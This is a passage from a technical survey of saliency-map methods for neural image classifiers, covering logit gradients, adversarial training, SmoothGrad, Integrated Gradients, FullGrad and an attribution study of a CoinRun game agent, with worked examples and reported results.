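Srinivas and Fleuret argue that these gradients are unreliable too. A tiny, fast ripple in the loss can dominate its derivatives, as in the earlier sine example. The loss gradient also nearly vanishes when the network is confident. At x1 = 5, the probability of "dog" is 0.99995 and the derivative with respect to x1 is only −0.00009, so a little noise left over from training could outweigh it.

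Neither problem is as serious as the logit shift. The ripple does change the probabilities slightly, and the gradient reflects that change correctly. The vanishing gradient affects the loss but not the logit difference, whose gradient stays at (2, 0) however confident the network is. The reply therefore succeeds against the logit shift, provided people use logit differences. Many use single logits instead, as Simonyan and colleagues and Smilkov and colleagues did.

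The argument also shows only what is possible. In practice, nobody alters a classifier's logits to make its gradients look like a teapot, and the gradients of ordinary networks are somewhat related to the input image. Cross-entropy doesn't require this relation, so something else must explain it.

### An implicit model of the data

The explanation that Srinivas and Fleuret propose treats the classifier as if it also described how likely each image is. They define the joint probability density of an image x and a label i as

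p(x, y = i) = exp(f_i(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal one. Dividing by the sum over all labels gives back the softmax, so this reading agrees with everything the classifier outputs. If all classes are equally common, it also follows that

∇ log p(x | y = i) = ∇f_i(x)

On this reading, the gradient of the dog logit shows how to make the picture more typical of dogs, which is different from making "dog" more probable than the other labels. Adding g changes how common each image is assumed to be, but not the choice between labels.

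Any softmax classifier can be read this way, whether or not its implied density resembles real photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that the closer the resemblance, the more structured the gradients look. They tested this by training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) in four ways. These included score matching, which pushes the logit gradients towards the gradients of the true log density; anti-score-matching, which pushes them away; and a penalty on the squared size of the logit gradient.

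To check the implied densities, they started from random images, repeatedly changed the pixels to raise one logit, and recorded how often a separately trained classifier assigned the resulting images to the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
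| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients with the image's mean value and measured accuracy, which should stay high if those pixels are unimportant. The score-matched and gradient-penalty networks did best, and the anti-score-matched network did worst. Their gradient maps ranked in the same order when judged by eye.

These results support a link between the implied density and the quality of the map, but the cause is uncertain. The gradient penalty isn't designed to model the data, yet it produced more recognisable images than score matching did, and Srinivas and Fleuret don't explain why. The score-matching objective also penalises the squared gradient, so small gradients might explain the improvement in both cases. The ordinary network's implied density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, which is hard to reconcile with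 the hypothesis and means that any model of photographs in ordinary networks is a poor one.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners either to avoid logit gradients or to use them only on networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty. Research on adversarial robustness points to the same remedy as the second option.

### Why adversarial training removes useless gradients

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the training images. Adversarial training first looks for the small change to each image that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. If each pixel may move by at most ε, the worst change moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. To a first approximation, this gives

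worst-case loss ≈ loss + ε · Σ_k |∂loss/∂x_k|

So adversarial training penalizes every nonzero derivative. Only a pixel that helps the prediction can offset the penalty by lowering the first term.

For example, suppose a classifier computes the score w1x1 + w2x2 and predicts the class from its sign. Pixel x1 is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Pixel x2 is in a corner of the picture and is always 0. The margin is how far the score lies on the correct side of zero, and ε is 0.1.

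| Weights, which are also the gradient | Margin on the original image | Margin after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3 | 2.5 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.7 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1.8 |

The first two rows have the same loss under ordinary training. Because x2 is always 0, the loss never changes with w2, so w2 keeps its random starting value and a saliency map shows a bright corner. Under adversarial training, changing w2 from 2 to 0 raises the worst-case margin, while cutting w1 from 3 to 2 lowers it, so the corner goes dark and x1 stays bright.

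Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, extend this reasoning to photographs. Realistic images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. From any photograph, some directions lead to other realistic images (a slightly darker coat, say) and most lead off the manifold, into speckle. The two parts of the gradient are at right angles, so a penalty on its squared size splits into two:

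‖∇f‖² = ‖∇f on the manifold‖² + ‖∇f off the manifold‖²

Shrinking the on-manifold part makes the training images harder to tell apart, but shrinking the off-manifold part does not, because no training image lies in those directions. Training therefore removes the off-manifold part first. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is not a rigorous proof. It assumes that a network can adjust the two parts independently.

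They also prove that the best possible classifier has no gradient on a "distractor", a part of the image that is statistically unrelated to the class. This holds only if the background is also unrelated to the noise on the object. A suppressor such as the heartbeat pixel is also unrelated to the class, but the best classifier has a large gradient on it. Adversarial training wouldn't reliably darken a suppressor either, because a suppressor helps the prediction.

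The same mechanism may explain why the maps follow outlines. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each can change by up to 0.03. These changes can erase or reverse a contrast of 0.02 between neighbouring hairs in a dog's fur, so a network that relies on that contrast will fail on the altered images. The edge between a dark dog and a bright wall, with a contrast of 0.5, still has a contrast of at least 0.44. A network that relies on strong edges therefore loses little accuracy, and its gradient is large where those edges are.

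Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found evidence of this shift. The maps of their adversarially trained networks were sparser and concentrated on contours. The main comparison used SmoothGrad, but they report that the plain gradient led to the same conclusion. They also repainted test photographs in the style of other pictures, which destroys texture and keeps most of the shape. Among the Tiny ImageNet photographs that each network had classified correctly, an ordinary network still recognised 7% after repainting, and the adversarially trained ones recognised 15% to 21%. On Caltech-256 photographs, the ordinary network recognised 17% and the adversarially trained ones 20% to 23%. A network that they undertrained to match the lower accuracy of the adversarially trained ones did no better than the ordinary network on either set, so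 low accuracy alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The speckle in an ordinary network's map therefore reflects, at least in part, real sensitivities that training did not penalize.

### Measurements of robustness and alignment

Tsipras and colleagues drew attention to these clearer maps in 2019 and called them an unexpected benefit of robustness. They judged them by eye. Etmann and colleagues replaced this judgement with a number, the alignment between an image x and the gradient ∇f of its predicted class:

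alignment = |x · ∇f| / ‖∇f‖

For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, alignment equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's answer. If the image is x = (3, 4) and the weights are (1, 0), alignment and distance are both 3. If the weights are (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the image, both are 5, the largest value possible for this image. In this simple case, a more robust classifier necessarily has a gradient that looks more like the image.

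Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven strengths of gradient penalty, and trained 16 smaller networks on handwritten digits. They estimated each network's robustness by using several attacks to find how much each of 1,000 images had to change before the prediction did. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, while on the digits it rose and then levelled off. None of these networks had adversarial training, so it isn't the only method that produces clearer maps.

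Within a single ImageNet network, however, there was no visible correlation between an image's robustness and its alignment. Robust networks have better-aligned maps on average, but how hard one photograph is to attack can't be used to judge whether its map is good. Alignment is also a doubtful measure of a good map, because a gradient scores higher for resembling the picture, including the background, whether or not the network relied on the parts that match.

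Srinivas and colleagues measured the two kinds of sensitivity separately. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with three robustness methods at many strengths, and used an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) to estimate which directions stay on the manifold. They used the gradient of the log density from a diffusion model (a type of image generator) as the reference for the maps, and scored how similar the maps looked to it with a measure that matches human judgements well.

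- With little or no robustness training, the networks were accurate but more sensitive off the manifold than on it, and their gradients looked unlike the diffusion model's.
- At intermediate strengths, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity hardly moved. The similarity of the gradients peaked in this range.
- With very strong training, on-manifold sensitivity fell too. Accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients became less similar again.

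This pattern appeared with all three methods, as the split penalty predicts, so more robustness doesn't always improve the map. But the diffusion model captures what images of a class look like, not how a classifier tells classes apart, so the comparison again favours maps that resemble the data. Srinivas and colleagues call the diffusion model a proxy for the gradient of an ideal classifier, since no ideal classifier is available.

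A more direct test used handwritten digits with a letter "A" added as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger in a robust network. This is better evidence about location than any similarity score because, as with BlockMNIST, the researchers knew where the class information was.

### Building smoothing into the network

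In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combine adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first block of layers, they blur each feature map with a 3 × 3 filter, mix the channels with learned weights and add the result to the unblurred maps. The network trains with this smoothing in place, so it is part of the classifier rather than a correction to the finished saliency map.

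The table compares the plain gradients of three networks on each dataset. Sparsity is 0 if every pixel has the same score and 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero score. Instability is the largest relative change in the map under small changes to the image, divided by the change in the logits. Faithfulness is the ROAD score, which depends on how much the network's performance falls when the highest-scoring pixels are replaced and the network is not retrained.

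| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Accuracy under attack | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
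| | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Accuracy under attack | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the two small-image datasets but barely changed their faithfulness. Smoothing raised faithfulness noticeably only on Imagenette, where the network's error rate was 33.4%, compared with 3.7% for the ordinary network.

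Bhusal and colleagues emphasise that instability rose under adversarial training. Smoothing with this filter partly reversed the rise, but instability stayed above the ordinary network's on all three datasets. A median filter brought it below on Fashion MNIST and Imagenette. The measure may also overstate the instability of robust networks, because it divides by the change in their logits. Those logits move less when the image changes, so the result can be larger even if the map is no less steady. When they simply added noise to the image and compared the maps with and without it, adversarial training made the maps more stable, and smoothing helped further.

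They also showed maps from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. When asked which map was easiest to understand, 58% chose the smoothed network's, 27% the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary one's. On a five-point scale, trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for the ordinary network, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. Yet on both datasets the two networks the students trusted more make about twice as many errors on unaltered images as the ordinary one, so a pleasing map seems to be a bad reason to trust a classifier.

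Training for clearer maps may not always reduce accuracy. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that training directly for stable saliency maps on handwritten digits improved the maps with little effect on accuracy. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026), in *SaliencyDecor*, discourage correlated features and train the network to give the same answer when the pixels with the smallest gradients are masked. They report sharper maps and a small gain in accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.1% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They tested whether the top pixels matter only on handwritten digits, where masking those pixels reduced the new network's accuracy faster. That test compared different networks, so the faster drop might also mean that the new network copes less well with missing pixels.

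### A clear map of a different network

All these remedies change the weights, so the clear map belongs to a new network. If a hospital already uses a classifier and someone trains a robust copy to explain it, the map describes the copy rather than the classifier in use. Zhang and Zhu found that their robust networks relied more on shape and less on texture than ordinary ones, so the two kinds of network can give the same answer using different features.

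Srinivas and Fleuret report some contrary evidence. In a second version of their pixel test, they used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to remove from the images shown to the ordinary network. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalty networks identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradient did. Another network's gradient map can therefore be more informative about a network than its own, at least for finding unimportant pixels.

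That is a fairly easy task, however. Any map that separates the object from the background would probably do well, even an outline drawn by hand, because most classifiers still work when some of the background is removed. The borrowed map is least reliable when an explanation is most needed, which is when the network in use relies on the wrong features. If that network recognises dogs partly by the grass behind them and the robust copy doesn't, the copy's map will highlight the dog but not the grass.

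The objection no longer applies if the retrained network replaces the old one, because the map then describes the classifier that makes the decisions. Whether the replacement is worthwhile depends on the loss of accuracy, which ranged from about 10 to 30 percentage points in Bhusal and colleagues' experiments. If nobody can retrain or replace the network, a clearer map requires a different calculation on the same weights.

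## Averaging gradients over many inputs: SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

Two widely used methods replace the gradient at one image with the average gradient over many images, without changing the network's weights. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the photograph, mainly to address fluctuation. Integrated Gradients averages over a series of images running from a baseline, usually a black image, to the photograph, mainly to address saturation.

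### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred function

To make a SmoothGrad map, Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, repeat this with fresh noise, and average the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x + ε_i)

Here f is the logit, n is the number of copies, and each ε_i is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Judging by eye, Smilkov et al. got the best maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

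*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) writes SmoothGrad as an expected value, which the average approaches as n grows. Because the average of the derivatives equals the derivative of the average,

E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇E[f(x + ε)]

The right-hand side is the exact gradient of a different function, the average logit over noisy copies of x. SmoothGrad therefore averages the network's response over neighbouring images and does not blur the picture itself.

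For the oscillating function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), whose slope swings between −9 and 11, the average slope under Gaussian noise is

1 + 10 cos(1000x) · e^(−(1000σ)²/2)

With σ = 0.01, the exponential is about 2 × 10^−22, so the average slope is 1 to twenty decimal places, whatever x is. In the earlier two-pixel example, 2x1 + x2 + 0.01 sin(1000x2), SmoothGrad gives (2, 1) for every image, so it ranks the pixels correctly. The noise has to be wide compared with the ripple's period of 0.006, and with σ = 0.001 the average slope at x = 0 is still 7.1.

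These figures assume infinitely many copies. At σ = 0.01, the slope varies between copies with a standard deviation of 7.1, so an average of 50 copies has a standard error of 1.0, as large as the true value of 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 5,000 copies. A real network may have milder ripples, but 50 copies don't guarantee a good estimate of the blurred gradient.

Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random photographs and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background. In pictures with two objects, they subtracted one class's map from the other's, and SmoothGrad seemed to separate the objects better than the other methods. They had no ground truth for these comparisons, and they acknowledge that SmoothGrad may sharpen maps for some other reason, such as noise affecting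 some textures more than others.

Averaging gradients can't add spatial information that none of them contains. The four-pixel classifier that adds its inputs has the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1) for every noisy copy, so its SmoothGrad map is also (1, 1, 1, 1). The recommended noise is clearly visible, at about 26 to 51 brightness steps out of 255 for an image that uses the full range. The map therefore describes how the network responds to grainy versions of the photograph, which could differ from how it responds to the photograph itself.

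### Squaring before averaging

In the retraining tests, Hooker and colleagues found that ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient, while squared SmoothGrad did far better than either. The squared version squares each copy's derivative before averaging. If g is the derivative with respect to one pixel, then

E[g²] = (E[g])² + Var(g)

The first term is the square of the SmoothGrad score. The second is the variance of the derivative across copies, which is the fluctuation that SmoothGrad removes. VarGrad, another method that did well in those tests, uses the variance alone. For the two-pixel example with σ = 0.01, the scores are:

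| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 1 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 4 | 51 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 50 |

The ripple in x2 adds so much variance that squaring reverses SmoothGrad's correct ranking. Squared SmoothGrad measures how strongly the logit responds to a pixel, in either direction, for inputs near the image, so it isn't just a cleaner version of SmoothGrad.

Squaring the derivatives before averaging can be useful because it stops positive and negative values from cancelling. Suppose the derivative at some pixel is +3 for half the copies and −3 for the other half. The logit is sensitive to that pixel in every copy, but SmoothGrad gives it 0, while the squared version gives it 9. This may partly explain the good retraining scores, though the tests also give higher scores to maps whose bright pixels form clumps.

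*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) shows with a general argument that squared SmoothGrad can produce contradictory maps when its settings change. In the two-pixel example at x2 = 0.0016, squared SmoothGrad gives (4, 1.5) with σ = 0.0001 and (4, 51) with σ = 0.01. A squared map is therefore hard to interpret unless its noise level is stated.

### Saturation and the path from a baseline

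SmoothGrad stays close to the image, which is a weakness if the network's response is flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate saturation with a function that a single ReLU can compute:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

For the values used here, this is the same as min(x, 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as x does and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, even though reducing x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives only 0.0000003, because almost none of the noisy copies fall below 1.

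Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance travelled, 2, gives 1, which is x's full contribution. For an image x and a baseline x′, the score of pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image. With a black baseline, the photograph brightens steadily.

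The scores add up to the change in the output, a property known as completeness:

Σ_i IG_i = f(x) − f(x′)

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. For min(x, 1), the slopes at five steps of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 0.8 instead of the true contribution of 1. Checking for completeness reveals the error, and using more steps reduces it. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value.

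Sundararajan, Taly and Yan derived Integrated Gradients from axioms because they couldn't find an experiment that showed whether a poor result came from the explanation, the network, or the changes made to the image. The sensitivity axiom says that if an image and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this for min(x, 1), because the gradient is zero when x is above 1. The implementation invariance axiom says that two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail this second axiom, while Integrated Gradients satisfies both.

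Saturation also occurs in real classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of an Inception V4 network as the input changes from the baseline to a photograph. The output for the correct class rises early and soon levels off, so most of the large gradients come from the start of the path. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) likewise found, over 100 validation images, that Integrated Gradients assigns most of its scores while the path is still far from the finished image. The map therefore mostly shows which pixels make a faint picture recognisable, and the network may rely on other pixels at full brightness.

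### What completeness leaves open

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not their locations. A map that assigned the whole change in the logit to one pixel of a blank wall would still satisfy completeness. In Integrated Gradients, the path determines how the total is divided among the pixels.

For f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the straight path gives each pixel a score of 0.5. If x1 rises to 1 before x2 starts to change, the scores are (0, 1), and in the opposite order they are (1, 0). All three paths satisfy completeness, because each pair of scores sums to 1, the change in f between the baseline and the input.

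The main argument for the straight path is symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the output, and both have the same value in the image and the same value in the baseline, they should get equal scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight path guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. The paper gives four other sets of axioms, each of which uniquely identifies Integrated Gradients within a class of methods.

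But people can reasonably disagree about the axioms. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1 because x1 is the smaller value along the path. Changing one feature at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

A straight path can also leave the speckle in place. Consider

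f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + 0.01 sin(1000(x1 − x2))

Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two pixels are always equal, so the sine stays at zero and its slope stays at its maximum. The gradient is (11, −9) at every step, so the Integrated Gradients scores are also (11, −9). They add up to the correct total, 2, but they make the pixels appear to conflict strongly, even though both contribute about equally to any visible change. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.01 gives (1, 1) because its noise moves the pixels independently. Smilkov and colleagues found that averaging Integrated Gradients maps over noisy copies made them look more coherent, which is consistent with this example.

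### How the picture and the baseline get into the map

Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by x − x′, the input minus the baseline. With a black baseline, this difference is the image itself, so, as with gradient × input, the image's outlines can appear in the map even if the average gradient has none.

In a ReLU network without biases, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives exactly the same map as gradient × input. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) uses the fact that doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. Dimming the photograph doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, so the gradient is the same all along the path from black. In an ordinary ReLU network, any difference between the two maps depends on the biases.

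A black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of zero, as in gradient × input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the whale are missing from the map. The article also gives a medical example, in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar reading of zero gets a score of zero, although it would be fatal.

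Changing the baseline to another colour moves the blind spot to that colour. The article considers several alternatives, each with a drawback:

| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The valid image farthest from the photograph | It still contains a lot of information about the photograph |
| A blurred copy of the photograph | Pixels that resemble their neighbours tend to score low |
| An image of random noise | Some pixels match the noise by chance and score close to zero |

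Averaging over many random baselines removes the chance matches. A version called expected gradients draws a new baseline and a new point on the path for each sample. If the baselines are noisy copies of the photograph, the calculation is similar to SmoothGrad, except that it multiplies each gradient by the noise in that copy. For a linear classifier, SmoothGrad returns the weights, while expected gradients with these baselines averages to zero because the copies are, on average, the same as the photograph.

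Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report the baseline and the path along with the map.

### Newer paths and the tests that rank them

Several refinements keep completeness but replace the straight path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes the least important pixels first. In its flower pot example, the resulting map has less noise outside the pot than the straight-path map.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use only the picture and the baseline to choose the path. They use singular value decomposition to write the difference between the two as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength, and the path adds the strongest patterns first. In a photograph, the strongest patterns usually capture broad structure and the weakest capture texture and noise.

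Here is a small case, with slashes between the rows:

3 1 / 1 3 = (2 2 / 2 2) + (1 −1 / −1 1)

The two patterns have strengths, or singular values, of 4 and 2. With the settings Kim, Lee and colleagues use, the uniform pattern grows from the start of the path and is complete 40% of the way along. The checkered pattern starts at 30% and is complete at 70%. On the straight path, both would grow at the same rate from beginning to end.

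Kim, Lee and colleagues report cleaner maps and better scores than earlier path methods on several image datasets, with almost no extra computation. They prove that adding whole patterns from strongest to weakest approximates the final image as closely as possible for a given number of patterns. But they stress that the proof covers only the images along the path and doesn't guarantee that the map is faithful to the network.

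*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* compares several paths, and which one does best depends on the test. Blur-IG, which starts with a blurred picture and sharpens it, did best in tests that insert or delete pixels in order of score size. IDG did best at locating objects with a ResNet-50. The paper's own method, Reveal-IG, collects most of its scores late in the path, near the actual image. In tests on artificial data, scores collected early produced false shadows in the map.

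The usual tests for these refinements are insertion and deletion. Insertion adds the top-ranked pixels to a blank image, deletion removes them from the photograph, and both track the class probability as the pixels change. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) points out that deletion results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Filling them with black creates unnatural patches, while blurring them keeps the picture's coarse structure.

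Replacing removed pixels with black also gives an unfair advantage to maps computed with a black baseline. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so a map's score doesn't suffer when it gives the killer whale's black pixels low attribution. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to produce maps that do well on insertion and deletion, so good scores on those tests are weak evidence that its maps are faithful in any other sense.

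### Why one map can't do both jobs

Srinivas and Fleuret turned the conflict between sensitivity and contribution into a theorem. It concerns piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU networks, which are exactly linear within each region of the space of images. The theorem says that, in general, no saliency map can have both of these properties:

- Weak dependence: within one linear region, the map depends only on the weights and bias that apply there, so it is the same for every image in the region.
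- Completeness: the map and the image together are enough to calculate the output. With a baseline, the maps of both images must be enough to calculate the difference between their outputs.

This definition of completeness is broader than the one for Integrated Gradients, because it allows any calculation and not just adding up the scores.

The proof relies on the map having too few scores to describe a linear function. For an image with D pixel values, the function has D weights and one bias, but the map has only D scores. Some different functions must therefore share a map, and nobody could recover both outputs from it. For example, with one pixel, 3x + 1 and 3x + 5 both have a gradient of 3. The proof assumes that the map varies smoothly with the weights. Otherwise, a method could hide the bias in the later digits of a score, though no practical method does. The theorem has exceptions,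 including networks without biases and cases where the image and the baseline lie in the same region.

The plain gradient has weak dependence but isn't complete. Integrated Gradients is complete but lacks weak dependence, and Srinivas and Fleuret show the consequence with a function of two inputs. It equals x1 + 3x2 if both inputs are at most 1, and 3x1 + x2 if both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are:

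| Input | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2 at all three inputs, yet Integrated Gradients ranks x2 first for one of them and ties the two for another. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. The scores are reasonable as a measure of contribution, because x2 accounts for more of the change in output along the early part of the path. They are a problem only for someone who reads them as sensitivities at the input.

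Their remedy is to give the biases scores too. For a ReLU network with pixels x and biases b,

f(x) = ∇_x f · x + ∇_b f · b

They call the two sets of terms together the full gradient, and it has both properties because it contains more numbers than a saliency map. For example, min(x, 1) can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2, the pixel x gets a score of 0, the first 1 gets a score of 1, and the 1 inside the ReLU gets a score of 0. The scores add up to 1, which is the correct output, and the method needs no baseline.

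In a convolutional network, the bias terms also have positions. In the earlier 3 × 3 example, the bright pixel has a value of 5 and a gradient of 2, so it scores 10. The convolution has a bias of −1 and receives a gradient of 2 only at its top-left window, so the bias scores −2 there. The two scores add up to the logit, 8. Position enters the bias term through the ReLU gate, as it does for the pixel gradient.

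FullGrad combines these terms into a single saliency map. It takes absolute values, rescales each layer's maps, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them to the map of gradient × input. Because the result is a single saliency map, the theorem applies to it, and Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that it can't have both properties. FullGrad also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers.

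FullGrad did well in two experiments. When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the pixels it ranked lowest in ImageNet photographs, a VGG-16's output changed less than when they used the rankings from Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. In a retraining test on CIFAR-100, removing FullGrad's top-ranked pixels reduced accuracy the most. This test favours smooth maps, and enlarging coarse layers makes FullGrad's maps smooth. In another test, which required removing the parts of a handwritten 8 that distinguish it from a 3, FullGrad worked poorly until Srinivas and Fleuret stopped taking absolute values when combining the maps.

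### Integrated Gradients inside a game-playing agent

Integrated Gradients can start from the activations of a hidden layer instead of the pixels, which avoids the noise that the earlier layers add to the backward pass. In 2020, researchers used it this way on an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The agent receives one 64 × 64 image at a time and outputs an action and a value, which is roughly its estimated chance of reaching the coin.

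The researchers explained the value using the third of five convolutional layers. They averaged the gradient over ten steps from a baseline of all-zero activations in that layer to the actual activations. This gave a score for every channel at every position in the layer's grid. They then grouped the channels into a few features and labelled each feature by looking at game images that activated it strongly. The features included buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left.

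They used L2 pooling in the network because its gradients change more continuously than those of max pooling. L2 pooling outputs the square root of the sum of the squares in each window. For a window containing 3, 4, 0 and 0, it outputs 5 and multiplies the gradient by 0.6 for the first cell and 0.8 for the second. Max pooling sends the whole gradient to the second cell, and would switch it to the first if that cell's value rose above 4. Using five convolutional layers instead of twelve, which concentrated the object-detecting features in one layer, seemed to help more than any other design choice.

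The scores were very sparse. In one image the researchers picked as an example, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute score. For display, they smoothed the scores over neighbouring positions, which made strong scores easier to see but blurred their exact location.

Most scores had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies. In the same example, however, the buzzsaw feature had a positive score right next to a negative one. The researchers' best guess is that correlated features caused this. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, a network could add 1% to the value for each, or add 3% for coins and subtract 1% for walls, with much the same result. In the second case, the wall's negative score would be correct for the network but misleading about the game, much like the score of a suppressor variable.

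The maps helped explain some of the agent's mistakes. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another it dropped from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

To test the labels, the researchers changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored one feature everywhere in the image, then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that each version failed, by cause.

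| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Blinding the agent to buzzsaws made it hit them about 34 times as often, with no increase in other failures. The second edit was less precise because it also increased collisions with enemies moving right, though enemies in the game can change direction. General damage to the network can't explain either result, so the features do much of what their labels suggest.

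The blindness was only partial. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws.

They also found that more of an agent's features were interpretable when it had trained on more levels. Two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable after training on 100 levels, depending on the run and the rater, and between 70% and 96% after training on 100,000. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and the researchers regard the result as illustrative.

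The editing experiment is stronger evidence than most tests of pixel maps, because the edit changes the network's behaviour as the researchers predicted. But the edit removes a feature at every position at once, so it tests which feature the network uses but not where the network uses it. The scores coincide with visible objects on the screen, which is evidence that they fall in the right place, but much of that position comes from the hidden layer's grid.

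## Changing the backward pass: DeconvNet and Guided Backprop

Like the plain gradient, DeconvNet and Guided Backprop use one image and one backward pass, but they change the backward step at each ReLU. Their maps are much cleaner than gradient maps and often look like a pencil drawing of the object. However, the values in these maps are no longer derivatives, and much of the detail comes from the input image.

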